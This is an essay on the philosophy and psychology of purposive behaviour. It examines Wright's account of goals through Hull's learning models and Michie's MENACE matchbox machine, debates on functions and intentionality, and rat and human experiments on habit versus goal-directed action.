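- Explanation: B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Definitions based on plasticity and persistence depend only on what a system would achieve in various circumstances. Wright also asks why the system acts as it does. The marble in the bowl meets the tendency condition, since rolling downhill usually takes it to the bottom. But it rolls because of gravity and the slope beneath it, and it would set off in the same way if the bowl had a hole in the bottom. The fact that rolling leads to the bottom does not help explain why the marble rolls.

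Like Hull's account of the rat and its earlier meals, the conditions do not require a cause in the future.

### The first success and the learned response

In the first cycle of Hull's table, the organism makes z only because failure has weakened x and y. It would have made z at that moment even if z had produced nothing. The first z therefore meets Wright's tendency condition but not his explanation condition, so by his account the organism did not make it for the sake of the reward.

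By the fourth cycle the organism tries z first, only because earlier rewards have strengthened it. The organism now makes z because acts of that kind have brought the reward, which seems to be what Wright requires. This condition holds even in the variation where success adds no strength and the organism learns only from the failure of x and y, since z keeps its strength of 1.0 only because it never fails.

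A person can meet the explanation condition on the first attempt. Someone who presses an unfamiliar button marked "lift" does so because she believes it will bring the lift. Her belief explains her action, as past rewards explain the behaviour of Hull's organism.

But the organism does z because z brought the reward in the past, not because it does so now. When the reward moves from z to y, the organism still begins with z, for the same reason. The act then fails the tendency condition, because z no longer tends to bring the reward. Yet a man who walks to a baker's that closed down yesterday is still going there to buy bread. To include him, Wright's "tends" has to refer to the conditions in which the agent learned or formed the belief, even if they have since changed.

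### Michie's matchboxes

In 1961 the British scientist Donald Michie described a learning machine simple enough that one can calculate how much its past results explain each act. The machine, MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), plays first in noughts and crosses. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) gives its rules.

The machine has 287 matchboxes, one for each position that the opening player can face, counting rotations and mirror images as the same position. Each box has its position drawn on the front and contains coloured beads, with a different colour for each possible move. To find the machine's move, the operator takes the box that matches the board, shakes it and tilts it forward. The colour of the first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front determines the move.

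At the start, a box for the opening move contains four beads of each colour. Boxes for the machine's second, third and fourth moves contain three, two and one of each. After the game, the operator goes back to the boxes used and changes their contents:

| Result for MENACE | Change to each box used |
|---|---|
| Defeat | Remove the bead that determined the move |
| Draw | Add one bead of the same colour |
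| Win | Add three beads of the same colour |

Suppose MENACE is about to make its fourth move, three squares are empty, and only one of them wins. The box contains three beads, so the chance of the winning move is one in three. If that bead comes out, the operator puts it back with three more like it. The box now contains six beads, four of them the winning colour, and the chance has doubled to two in three.

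A win raises the chance of repeating an opening move much less. Because of symmetry there are only three openings, in a corner, at a side or in the centre, so the first box holds twelve beads, four for each opening. After a win the chance of repeating the opening rises from 4 in 12 to 7 in 15, or from 33 to 47 per cent. Michie intended this difference, since a move near the end of a game is probably more responsible for the result than one near the beginning.

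MENACE first makes the winning fourth move by chance. When the position comes up again, three of the four winning beads are in the box only because the move won before. If one of those three comes out, the earlier win clearly helps to explain the move, but the fourth bead was there from the beginning. It would be absurd to say that the machine played for the win with one bead and not with another of the same colour. So Wright's explanation condition fits the machine's preference for the move better than it fits any single move.

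MENACE can also learn from luck. If an inattentive opponent fails to exploit a bad move and MENACE goes on to win, the bad move gains three beads, as do its other moves in that game. MENACE will then make the bad move more often because it once led to a win, even though it tends to lose against a competent player. Removing the extra beads takes three defeats. Such a move has the kind of history the explanation condition requires, but it fails the tendency condition.

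Michie found a similar weakness when he had a Pegasus 2 computer simulate the boxes. The program could play both sides at about a game a second. He let it learn against an opponent that moved at random, and in two runs it never reached faultless play. He thought the rewards and penalties were almost certainly too strong, so that the program had "jumped to premature conclusions" and never fully got rid of them. When both sides learned, each was playing at a nearly expert standard after a few hundred games.

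Much of what MENACE does after practice is therefore purposive on Wright's account. But nothing in the boxes represents a win, and the machine does not predict where a move will lead. If his account is correct, behaviour can have a purpose without any of the features of a plan.

### Leaks, obesity and selection

Wright's definition of a function resembles his definition of a goal. The function of X is Z if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Hearts exist today because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, so the heart's function is to pump blood.

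In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse replied with cases that fit this definition but seem to involve no function. Garson describes two of them in *Function and Teleology*. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical, which knocks out any scientist who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but hardly anyone would say that this is its function. In the second case, a man's obesity may make him inactive, and his inactivity may keep him obese, but the function of his obesity is not to make him inactive.

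The second case is also a problem for Wright's account of behaviour. The man's sitting tends to keep him heavy, and he goes on sitting partly because it has had this effect. By Wright's two conditions, he sits for the sake of staying heavy, though he may be trying hard to lose weight.

Many philosophers responded by requiring selection. According to what Garson calls the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it over alternatives. Nothing favoured the leak over other leaks for being better at knocking people out. Learning favours some acts over others, though it is not natural selection. Hull's organism makes z instead of x and y because of what each led to, whereas the obese man's sitting was not selected over other ways of staying heavy.

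In a later paper, *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) defends a version of the theory that includes more than natural selection. On this view, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to persist or reproduce more than others in a population. A population is a group of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. The leaks in a hose therefore have no function, even if there are ten of them, some noxious and some harmless, and the scientists manage to mend only the harmless ones. The noxious leaks last longer, but no leak affects another's chance of repair.

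The beads in a matchbox seem to form such a population. Each extra bead of the winning colour makes the others less likely to come out, and the operator adds or removes beads of a colour only when a bead of that colour has come out. This gives an exact difference between a learned preference in MENACE and Boorse's leak. Critics have attacked Garson's use of populations, but the more general requirement that an act prevailed over others because of its results is enough to exclude the leak.

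Boorse raised another difficulty about traits that have lost their use. The eyes of a cave fish exist partly because they helped its distant ancestors to see, yet they no longer have that function. Some selected-effects theorists therefore count only recent selection. The philosopher Paul Griffiths proposed defining the recent period as the time in which the trait would be expected to shrink if it were contributing nothing.

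Old habits raise the same problem, and the answer is similar. Unrewarded responses weaken through extinction, so z can stay first over many cycles only if the reward has come fairly recently. A habit that stopped being rewarded yesterday may still count as directed to the reward, but it will soon lose that status.

### What the inner state indicates

A habit is useful only if it occurs on the right occasions. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske used this fact to explain how an animal could act for a reason of its own. His central idea is that some inner states indicate conditions outside the animal, as a ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door.

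Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and gets sick. The sight of the orange and black wings produces a brain state that indicates a monarch. Afterwards, the same state makes the jay avoid such butterflies. Learning has connected the state with avoidance because of what the state indicates. If the state had occurred at random, avoiding things when it occurred would not have spared the jay any sickness, and the connection would not have lasted.

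In Dretske's account, the state now has the function of indicating monarchs, so it can be wrong. If the jay avoids a harmless butterfly with similar markings, the state has misrepresented it as a monarch. Hull's dog made a comparable mistake when it put out its paw at the painted sign after somebody had removed the lever.

Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why pressing the button rings a bell rather than, say, opening the garage. Orange wings trigger the jay's avoidance today. The structuring cause is what the jay's inner state used to indicate, which explains why orange wings lead to avoidance at all.

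The matchboxes fit this account fairly well. An open box indicates a position on the board. If somebody shuffled the drawings between games, beads added for one position would determine moves in another, and the machine would not develop useful preferences. So a box comes to produce a certain move partly because of what it indicates. One could object that the operator indicates the position, since he compares the drawings with the board. This objection does not apply to the Pegasus program, which identifies the positions itself.

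Dretske did not extend the account to every device that reacts to its surroundings. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms, and somebody connected it to the boiler because its shape indicates the temperature. The connection exists because of the installer's reasons, so Dretske did not think it gave the thermostat reasons of its own. He treated inborn reflexes somewhat similarly. One argument for this comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that natural selection explains why a population has many members with a certain trait, not why a particular member has it. Capraru accepts this argument in *Teleological functional explanations*. Learning, unlike natural selection, changes the individual whose behaviour needs explaining.

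The main objection is that Dretske's explanation is about the past. Once the connection exists, the state produces avoidance because of its chemistry and its links with other cells, whatever it once indicated. If Michie had put four winning beads and two others in the fourth-move box on the first day, it would behave exactly like the trained box, which gained three of its winning beads through play. So what the trained box indicated during earlier games makes no difference to which bead comes out next.

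Dretske could answer that he wanted to explain why this box favours this move, not the roll of the bead. Earlier games explain the preference in one box, and Michie's hand explains it in the other. This answer is good but incomplete. People who say that a woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain usually mean that the content of her belief made a difference this morning. Dretske showed how that content could have shaped her earlier, which is a weaker claim.

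Every theory that depends on history implies that two identical things can differ because their pasts differ. Philosophers discuss this with the case of Swampman, an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance in a swamp. Capraru accepts that Swampman's organs have no functions, because they have no history. By the same reasoning, a matchbox that filled with the right beads by accident would have learned nothing, even though an opponent could not tell it from one that had learned.

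### Charles Taylor's case against Hull

Koons (1998) also attributes Wright's two conditions to the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who published *The Explanation of Behaviour* in 1964. (He is not the Richard Taylor who criticised the cybernetic definition of purpose.) But Charles Taylor used the idea against theories like Hull's, because he used a stricter sense of "because".

Charles Taylor held that to explain an act by its purpose is to say that the agent did it because the goal required it in that situation. This must also be the basic explanation. If a deeper law connected the act with stimuli or nerves without referring to the goal, the act would only appear to happen for the sake of the goal. Taylor regarded it as a factual question whether animals are purposive in this sense. He thought that psychologists who tried to explain behaviour by stimulus and response were failing,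 and that their failure supported the ordinary view that animals are purposive.

Suppose a rat enters a crossroads from the south and turns left to reach food. The next day it enters from the north and turns right, making the opposite movement to reach the same place. If we describe the rat by its goal, one rule covers both days, that it turns whichever way leads to the food. A theory that connects stimuli with movements needs a separate connection for each turn, and Hull tried to supply these with his habit families. Charles Taylor thought that such theories could account for the evidence only by adding further hypotheses, and that their "responses" were often actions already described by what they achieved.

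The physiologist Denis Noble replied in the journal *Analysis* in 1967, arguing that nobody could discover by observation that a purposive law was basic in this sense. Whenever reaching the food requires a left turn, the rat and its surroundings are also in an arrangement that one can describe without mentioning what reaching the food requires. For example, the rat is at the south entrance, facing north, with food to the west. If the rat turns left whenever reaching the food requires it, it also turns left whenever one of these arrangements occurs. Every observation that fits the purposive law therefore fits a law about arrangements just as well.

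A supporter of Charles Taylor could say that such a law only lists what the rat does in particular arrangements. It gives no reason to expect the correct turn in a new one, whereas the purposive law does. This makes the purposive law better for predicting the rat, but it does not show that the law is basic, because a mechanism may explain why the rat turns correctly in new arrangements. The torpedo that steers by sound also turns correctly from positions it has never been in, and its wiring explains every turn.

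If Hull's theory failed, that would not establish Charles Taylor's view, because a better set of goal-free laws might replace Hull's. The theory's success would eliminate purposes only if purposes had to be basic. Wright did not require this, so for him a mechanism that makes an act occur because of its results explains how the act is purposive.

Charles Taylor's account shows a limitation of trial-and-error learning that Wright's conditions can hide. MENACE makes a move because that move has led to wins in that position. If a position comes up for the first time and only one square will stop the opponent from winning, MENACE's chance of choosing that square depends only on the beads it started with. Like Hull's organism, it acts because of what has worked before, not because of what the situation now requires.

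### Whose purpose does the machine have?

Michie decided that three beads should be added after a win, so one might say that the purpose is his and the machine only carries it out. Aquinas similarly argued that things without intelligence cannot move towards an end unless an intelligent being directs them, "as the arrow is shot to its mark by the archer". In the passage Garson quotes, he concluded that God directs all natural things to their ends. Kant allowed biologists to describe organisms as if somebody had designed them for a purpose, but only as a guide to research.

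The American philosopher John Searle gave the argument its best-known modern form in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way that beliefs, desires and words are about something. Searle said that people attribute it to their tools by extension from themselves. They say that an automatic door knows when to open because it has a photoelectric cell, but nobody thinks the door understands anything. He argued that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

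Searle later separated three cases that are easily confused. A thirsty person really wants water. The words "I am thirsty" are about thirst only because speakers use them that way, so their meaning is borrowed. A man who says his lawn is thirsty is describing it as if it wanted water, but the lawn has no desire, not even a borrowed one. On his view, the label "win" on one of MENACE's outcomes has borrowed meaning, while saying that MENACE is trying to win is like saying that the lawn is thirsty.

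Michie set MENACE's goal by choosing which outcomes to reward, and he listed the positions. He did not build in the good moves, which the machine learned from the results of its games. Somebody who knew the rules but not how to play well could have built the same machine. If Michie had added beads for defeats and removed them for wins, MENACE would have learned to lose as effectively as it learned to win.

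A later version of Michie's computer program makes the standard of success depend partly on experience. It scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a defeat as −1, and compares each result with a weighted average of earlier ones. A draw therefore counts as a success if the program usually loses and as a failure if it usually wins. Suppose a move has an even chance of being chosen, and a win would double its odds if the average were 0. A draw then raises the chance of the move to about 59 per cent if the average is −0.5, but lowers it to about 41 per cent if the average is +0.5. Michie himself, however, chose the three values and the rule for averaging.

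In *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, Daniel Dennett argued that psychology has to explain intelligence without assuming it. An explanation that ends with a clever part inside the animal, or a clever builder outside it, leaves some of the intelligence unexplained. He valued natural selection and the law of effect because each can produce a good design from stupid parts. By this standard, a full explanation of MENACE would also have to explain Michie's choices. But human desires need explaining too, since people did not choose to find sugar pleasant or burns painful.

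Dennett developed the comparison in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He imagined a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen in a capsule. To protect the capsule for four hundred years, the man builds a robot that must find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots. He cannot foresee every situation, so he has to let the robot form its own plans, some of which may not suit him. Anyone who insists that the robot's purposes are merely borrowed from its owner must explain why human purposes are not borrowed from the genes, which, in a similar sense, built human bodies to preserve themselves. Dennett concluded that human intentionality is also derived, and that this does not diminish it.

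This is a strong reply to the argument that a machine cannot have a purpose of its own because somebody else chose the reward. If that argument were sound, people would have no purposes of their own either. The reply is weaker against Searle, who thought that brains produce conscious states with content of their own and that running a program does not. For him, this is why human thirst is original, and not merely that nobody designed it. We have no reason to think MENACE has conscious states. A critic can reply that consciousness and purpose are separate questions, but Searle would disagree.

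Capraru objects more generally to explaining all other purposes by purposes in the mind, since those need a natural explanation themselves. He proposes that a thing's function depends on its history and on what it contributed to the ends of whatever produced it. He defines those ends in the cybernetic way, as states that a system tends to reach by adjusting to circumstances. His definition of function covers both hearts and matchboxes, but it implies that MENACE's function is to serve Michie's ends. This leaves open whether MENACE also has ends of its own, which Capraru allows for sophisticated artefacts.

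A rat also depends on its reward in a way that MENACE does not, whoever chose the reward. A rat that learns badly may starve, whereas MENACE can lose every game without being damaged. If a purpose belongs to a creature because the creature depends on achieving it, then winning is not MENACE's own purpose. But a robot that had to find its own electricity would meet this requirement, even if an engineer had designed it to seek electricity.

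### Describing machines in psychological terms

Nicolas Rashevsky defended the use of psychological words for machines in a 1931 paper that also contained his design for a machine that recognises sounds. According to Cordeschi, he thought that an observer may say that certain systems "know", "desire", "infer" and "try". One of his reasons was that the machine carries out its trials on a different level from ordinary muscular responses. The other was that its behaviour is complicated and unpredictable, and an observer who can deal with it only from outside does not know in advance what it is acting for and has no other language to describe it.

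These reasons support different conclusions. A machine that really tries things out internally shares something with a person who thinks before acting, and the word "try" describes it. But if the observer uses the word only because he does not know how the machine works, it is a convenience that he could give up once he saw the wiring.

Dennett's account centres on prediction. An observer can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, or from its design, assuming it works properly. The observer can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. People do this with chess computers because no player can follow the electronics during a game. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour the intentional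 stance predicts reliably and fully is a believer in the full sense of the word. He denied that this makes belief a fiction, because the patterns the stance relies on are real.

The stance gives mixed results with MENACE. Someone who assumes that it wants to win will expect it to block an obvious threat, but in its first games it often doesn't. After a long tournament, the same assumption predicts its moves well in familiar positions and badly in rare ones. Anyone who can open the boxes can predict better by counting the beads, which gives the exact chance of every move.

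*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, turns the prediction test into a formula. It measures how well one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The procedure has these steps:

1. For every average utility that the system could achieve, find the most random way of choosing that achieves it. This adds no assumptions beyond the level of success.
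2. Find which of these ways of choosing best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Compare the accuracy of that prediction with the accuracy of assuming that every option is equally likely. The improvement is the system's goal-directedness with respect to that utility function.

The fourth-move box makes an easy example. Let the winning move have a utility of 1 and the two others 0. Before training, each move has a chance of one in three, so the supposition that the box pursues a win predicts no better than chance, and the score is 0. After one win the chances are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The most random way of winning two times in three gives exactly these figures. The improvement, in bits, is:

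(4/6) × log₂(4/6 ÷ 1/3) + (2/6) × log₂(1/6 ÷ 1/3) = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3

After a second win the score is about 0.6. If only winning beads were left, it would reach its maximum of log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* presents the measure as fitting the idea of how likely a system's success is to be accidental. The measure distinguishes a consistent winner from a lucky one. But a box that Michie had filled with four winning beads on the first day would also score 1/3, although no result had ever influenced its contents. The formula uses only the choices, so it cannot separate this box from the trained one, as Wright's explanation condition does.

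*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with the definition. It also criticises the alternative of searching for goals in a system's internal states, where it is hard to say what would count as a goal. It concludes that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively".

MENACE shows one way in which the observer's choices affect the score. Suppose it always opens in the centre, and let the utility be 1 for that opening and 0 for any other. An observer who treats symmetrical moves as the same, as Michie did, counts three possible openings and gets a score of log₂ 3. One who counts all nine squares gets log₂ 9, twice as much for the same play. The score therefore depends on how the system is described as well as on the system itself, but it is not arbitrary, because anyone who accepts the same list of options and the same utility function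 will get the same number.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. In such a simulation, a researcher could follow the changes that produced a preference, as one can follow the beads from game to game. A score based on finished behaviour leaves out this history.

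## Experiments that separate habit from planned action

If Michie had decided that he wanted MENACE to lose, the machine would have kept favouring moves that had led to wins until new results changed its beads, whereas a person playing for him could have started losing in the next game. Psychologists have looked for this difference in animals since the 1920s. They change what an act produces, or how much the result is worth to the animal, and watch what the animal does before it can learn from the change by trial and error.

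### Tinklepaugh's monkeys

In 1928 Otto Tinklepaugh, at the University of California, let a monkey watch while he hid a piece of banana under one of two cups. He put a screen in front of the cups for a while, then removed it and let the monkey choose. The monkey usually chose the right cup. On some trials he replaced the banana with lettuce while the screen hid the cups.

A monkey that had seen him hide lettuce normally took and ate it. But if it had seen him hide banana and found lettuce when it lifted the cup, it reached out and stopped without touching the lettuce. It looked under and around the cup, and sometimes turned and shrieked at the people in the room. Unless it was very hungry, it left the lettuce.

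A tendency strengthened by past rewards can explain why the monkey lifts a cup, but not which cup it lifts, since that depended on something the monkey had seen once, shortly before. It also does not explain why the monkey kept searching after finding lettuce, which was a good enough reward on other days. Something in the monkey must have corresponded to banana in particular. Hull's simple organism has nothing of this kind, although he meant the anticipatory goal reaction, an early fragment of the response to one particular food, to supply it.

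But the monkey showed surprise only after it had lifted the cup, so it may have expected banana without that expectation helping to cause the action.

### Rats that learned without food

Hugh Blodgett, also at California, published a different kind of experiment in 1929. Once a day, his hungry rats ran a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell gradually. Another group found nothing for six days and then found food on the seventh. After that one meal, these rats made far fewer errors on the eighth day, and they soon did about as well as the first group.

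Tolman and C. H. Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze of 14 choice points and three groups. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day the third group did about as well as the group that had always found food.

If every meal strengthens the turns that led to it, one meal should not improve a rat's performance as much as ten. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout while exploring the maze without a reward, and that the food gave them a reason to use what they knew. He later called this knowledge a cognitive map. The experiments became the classic examples of latent learning.

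Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, disputed the view, often found in textbooks, that these results refuted theories like Hull's. He reviewed 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004, and counted as errors the claims that the experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement and that behavioural theories could not account for them. The results themselves also give some reason for caution, because the rats that never found food improved a little too. Reaching the end of the maze got them out of it, which may have been a small reward.

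Hull's followers used this small reward in their reply. In his last theory Hull treated incentive, which depends on the size of the reward, as a separate factor that multiplies the strength of a habit. His ally Kenneth Spence traced incentive to the anticipatory goal reaction: a rat that has eaten at the end of the maze salivates as it runs, and this makes it run more vigorously. This could produce a sudden improvement. Suppose that after ten days in a maze without food, a rat's habit of turning the right way at a fork has a strength of 0.3 and its habit of turning the wrong way has a strength of 0.2. The incentive is only 0.1, so the two tendencies come to 0.03 and 0.02, a difference so small that chance variation often reverses it. One meal raises the incentive to 1 without strengthening either habit. The tendencies become 0.3 and 0.2, and the rat nearly always turns the right way.

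This is a good reply to Blodgett, and to Tolman and Honzik, but it works only if the rats already slightly favour the correct turns. In 1949 John Seward let rats explore a T-shaped maze with a different box at the end of each arm and no food in either. He then put each rat directly into one of the boxes and fed it there. When he returned the rats to the start, most of them went to the side where they had just eaten. Neither turn had ever led to food, so there was no difference in habit strength for an incentive to multiply.

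To explain this, a Hullian has to say why salivation should favour one turn when the rat cannot see either box from the fork. Perhaps, during exploration, part of the rat's response to the left-hand box began to occur as soon as the rat started to turn left. The meal would then have connected salivation with that partial response. Now, when the rat begins to turn left, the turn would evoke the partial response, which would evoke salivation, and the rat would keep going. This chain is possible, but it amounts to a record that the left turn leads to a certain box and that the box contains food, which is most of what Tolman meant by a map. It also requires the anticipatory goal reaction to select particular acts, and Greenwald found no good evidence in 1970 that it does.

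Not every experiment supported Tolman. Spence and Ronald Lippitt used a maze with water on one side and food on the other, and trained rats in it while they were thirsty but not hungry. When the rats were later hungry instead of thirsty, they mostly kept running to the water. They had seen the food on every visit to that side, but apparently did not use that experience.

Rats can also show latent learning outside a maze. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe two groups of thirsty rats that learned to press a lever, one for plain water and the other for a salt solution. Neither group was short of salt. The experimenters then deprived the rats of salt and let them press the lever again, but gave them no liquid. The rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed more. Both groups had been relieving their thirst, so a simple record of how rewarding the lever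 had been would not predict the difference. However, the box itself may have reminded the rats of salt and excited them, even if they had not connected salt with pressing the lever.

### Making the reward unpleasant

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, at Cambridge, designed a test in 1981 that deals with this doubt. It has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
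2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few such pairings it refuses the pellets.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, but pressing no longer produces anything.

The second stage changes how much the rat values the food without giving it any experience of pressing the lever for food it dislikes. The third stage must be run without food, because otherwise the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now brings something nasty. Hull's organism would pass a test that allowed such learning. When no food is given, its behaviour depends on response strengths that the injection did not change. Response z would still have a strength of 1.9, and the organism would still make it first.

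Adams and Dickinson gave rats two kinds of food, one for pressing a lever and the other free, and then used illness to make each rat dislike only one of them. The rats that came to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the rats that came to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general did not cause the difference.

In 1982 Adams varied how long rats were trained to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them with no pellets delivered. After 100 rewarded presses, rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than rats that had not. After 500, they pressed about as much. These rats still disliked the pellets, which no longer kept them pressing once the lever delivered food again, but their dislike had not affected their pressing before then.

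Psychologists therefore call an action goal-directed if it changes when the value of its outcome changes, and a habit if it does not. According to Dolan and Dayan, a goal-directed action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the animal must want that outcome at the time. Another test examines the animal's knowledge more directly. The experimenter gives the rat as much food when it leaves the lever alone as when it presses. The food is as valuable as before, but pressing no longer affects how much the rat gets, so a goal-directed rat presses less.

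Brain damage studies in rats also give some support to the distinction. If experimenters damage the part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, that is nearer the middle, habits appear early, whereas if they damage the part nearer the side, rats stay sensitive to the value of the food even after long training. Damaging two areas at the front of the brain produces a similar contrast. These opposite effects would be hard to explain if habits were just a weaker form of goal-directed action.

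A supporter of Hull could still explain the basic result without assuming that the rat knows what pressing does. After the injections, the pellets evoke nausea instead of salivation, so the sight of the lever may also evoke a little nausea and put the rat off pressing. Later experiments made this explanation harder to defend. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to earn one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. When they made one food unpleasant, the rats mainly gave up the act that had produced it. In 1996 Dickinson and several colleagues used a single pole that rats could push left for one food or right for another. The rats pushed less often in the direction that had produced the unpleasant food. They saw the same pole in either case, so the sight of it could not have determined which way they pushed.

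A Hullian could say that the feel of starting to push left evokes the nausea. In that case, part of the rat indicates what the push will produce before the push is complete, and whether the rat finishes depends on whether it still wants that outcome. So a representation of the outcome guides the rat's choice, even if that representation consists of bodily reactions. A rat that passes the test therefore has more than Hull's first organism had. It may still lack the other features of a plan, because it can pass without putting several steps in order or committing to a decision.

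Some later studies do not fit the view that actions start out goal-directed and become habits with training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats were sensitive to the value of their food after 16 sessions but not after two or eight, when they should have been most goal-directed. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to its value after at least 100 sessions.

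The reward schedule may explain part of this. The alcohol study used a ratio schedule, in which the number of presses determines the number of rewards, so a rat that presses faster earns more. Under an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. Extra presses earn almost nothing, so the rat gets less evidence that pressing affects its rewards. Habits form more readily under interval schedules, so the number of repetitions alone does not determine whether an action becomes a habit.

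### Stored values and models of consequences

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that habit and planned action correspond to two methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn which actions bring the most reward. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what the results are worth, and uses this to work out an action's value when it has to choose.

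*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulation of the devaluation test. An agent can press a lever or look in the food tray. It gets a reward of 1 if it presses and then looks, but nothing if it looks first or presses without looking. After training, the food's value changes to −1.

Take the model-free learner first. All its numbers start at 0. After each act, it moves the number for that act halfway towards the result:

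new value = old value + ½ × (result − old value)

The result of looking in the tray is the reward. Pressing brings no reward by itself, so its result is the best number stored for the situation that comes next. If the agent presses and then looks in the tray on every run, the numbers change as follows:

| Run | Pressing | Looking in the tray after a press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
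| 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

After long training, both numbers are close to 1. When the food is made unpleasant in a different place, neither number changes. In the test, the agent presses, finds an empty tray, and lowers the second number to 0.5. On the next run, the number for pressing falls to 0.75. The same happens to an agent whose food is still good, so the two agents press equally, as Adams's rats did after 500 presses.

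The model-based learner stores three facts: pressing puts food in the tray, looking in the tray then gets the food, and the food is worth 1. When it finds that the food makes it sick, it changes the food's value to −1. Its best option after pressing is now to leave the food alone, which is worth 0. It can get 0 without pressing, so it stops pressing at once, like the rats Adams trained for 100 presses.

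The same contrast applies to latent learning. While a maze is empty, a model-free learner's values all stay at 0. Once food is added, the simple version above passes the food's value back one step on each run, so it takes 14 runs to reach the first of 14 forks. More elaborate versions pass the value back faster by also crediting earlier acts, but they credit any wrong turns on the way too. A model-based learner can record where the passages lead before there is any food, so when it finds the food, it has to change only one fact.

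Planning with a model takes more computation. In a maze with 14 forks and two ways to turn at each, there are 16,384 possible routes to compare, whereas a model-free learner compares two stored numbers at a time. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain relies on whichever method is more certain. The model is more reliable after a few runs because it makes better use of limited experience. After many runs, the stored numbers are good enough, and the errors in a long calculation matter more. Others explain the shift from planning to habit as a trade-off between the speed of habits and the accuracy of planning.

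Dolan and Dayan mention that rats often hesitate at a fork and look one way and then the other, as if making such a calculation. Rats that do this more are better learners, and rats do it less as they become familiar with the maze. Some cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, are normally active when a rat is in a particular place. At a fork, they can also become active in a pattern that suggests the rat is mentally exploring the routes ahead. A rat doing this would be closer to Dennett's Popperian creature, which tests acts before performing them, than to anything Hull described.

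Unlike model-free values, Hull's habit strengths are not predictions of reward. But neither specifies what outcome an act produces, which is what matters in the devaluation test.

### The search for habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues seemed to show that long training turns people's actions into habits. Their subjects pressed keys to earn two snacks, for one day or for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

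De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits by long training. In one, 74 students learned to avoid a mild electric shock to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal. Some had two trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and counted how often the students still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Extra training made no difference, although 33 trials is few compared with the training Adams's rats received.

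This can't explain why their repetition of Tricomi's experiment in New York failed. Sixty-four hungry people pressed keys for chocolates or corn chips, then ate as much as they liked of one of the two foods. The table shows how their rate of pressing, in presses per second, changed between the end of training and the test.

| Training | Average presses in training | Snack still wanted | Snack eaten to satiety |
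|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 |
| 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 |

If the longer training had produced habits, the two changes in the bottom row would be closer together than those in the top row. They are slightly further apart, though not reliably so. The statistical analysis favoured no effect of training by about four to one. A parallel study in Amsterdam also found no effect.

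Two larger replications by other researchers also found no effect of training, but most people in both groups hardly adjusted their pressing. The researchers suggested that the task produced habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offered the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned in the test, so they could have been saving it for later, trying to do well or passing the time. A person who presses a key for food she wants is acting for a goal, even if the experimenter thinks she should be full.

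To test this, they replaced the snacks with money, and after training they turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of the 107 people they analysed, 71 clearly changed their behaviour. They included 40 of the 52 people trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 trained for one, the opposite of what the habit theory predicts. People who changed less tended to show a smaller difference in how much they liked the two outcomes. The correlation was only moderate, at 0.32, so this difference in liking does not explain every case, but it seems to me a better explanation than habits that reach full strength in a day.

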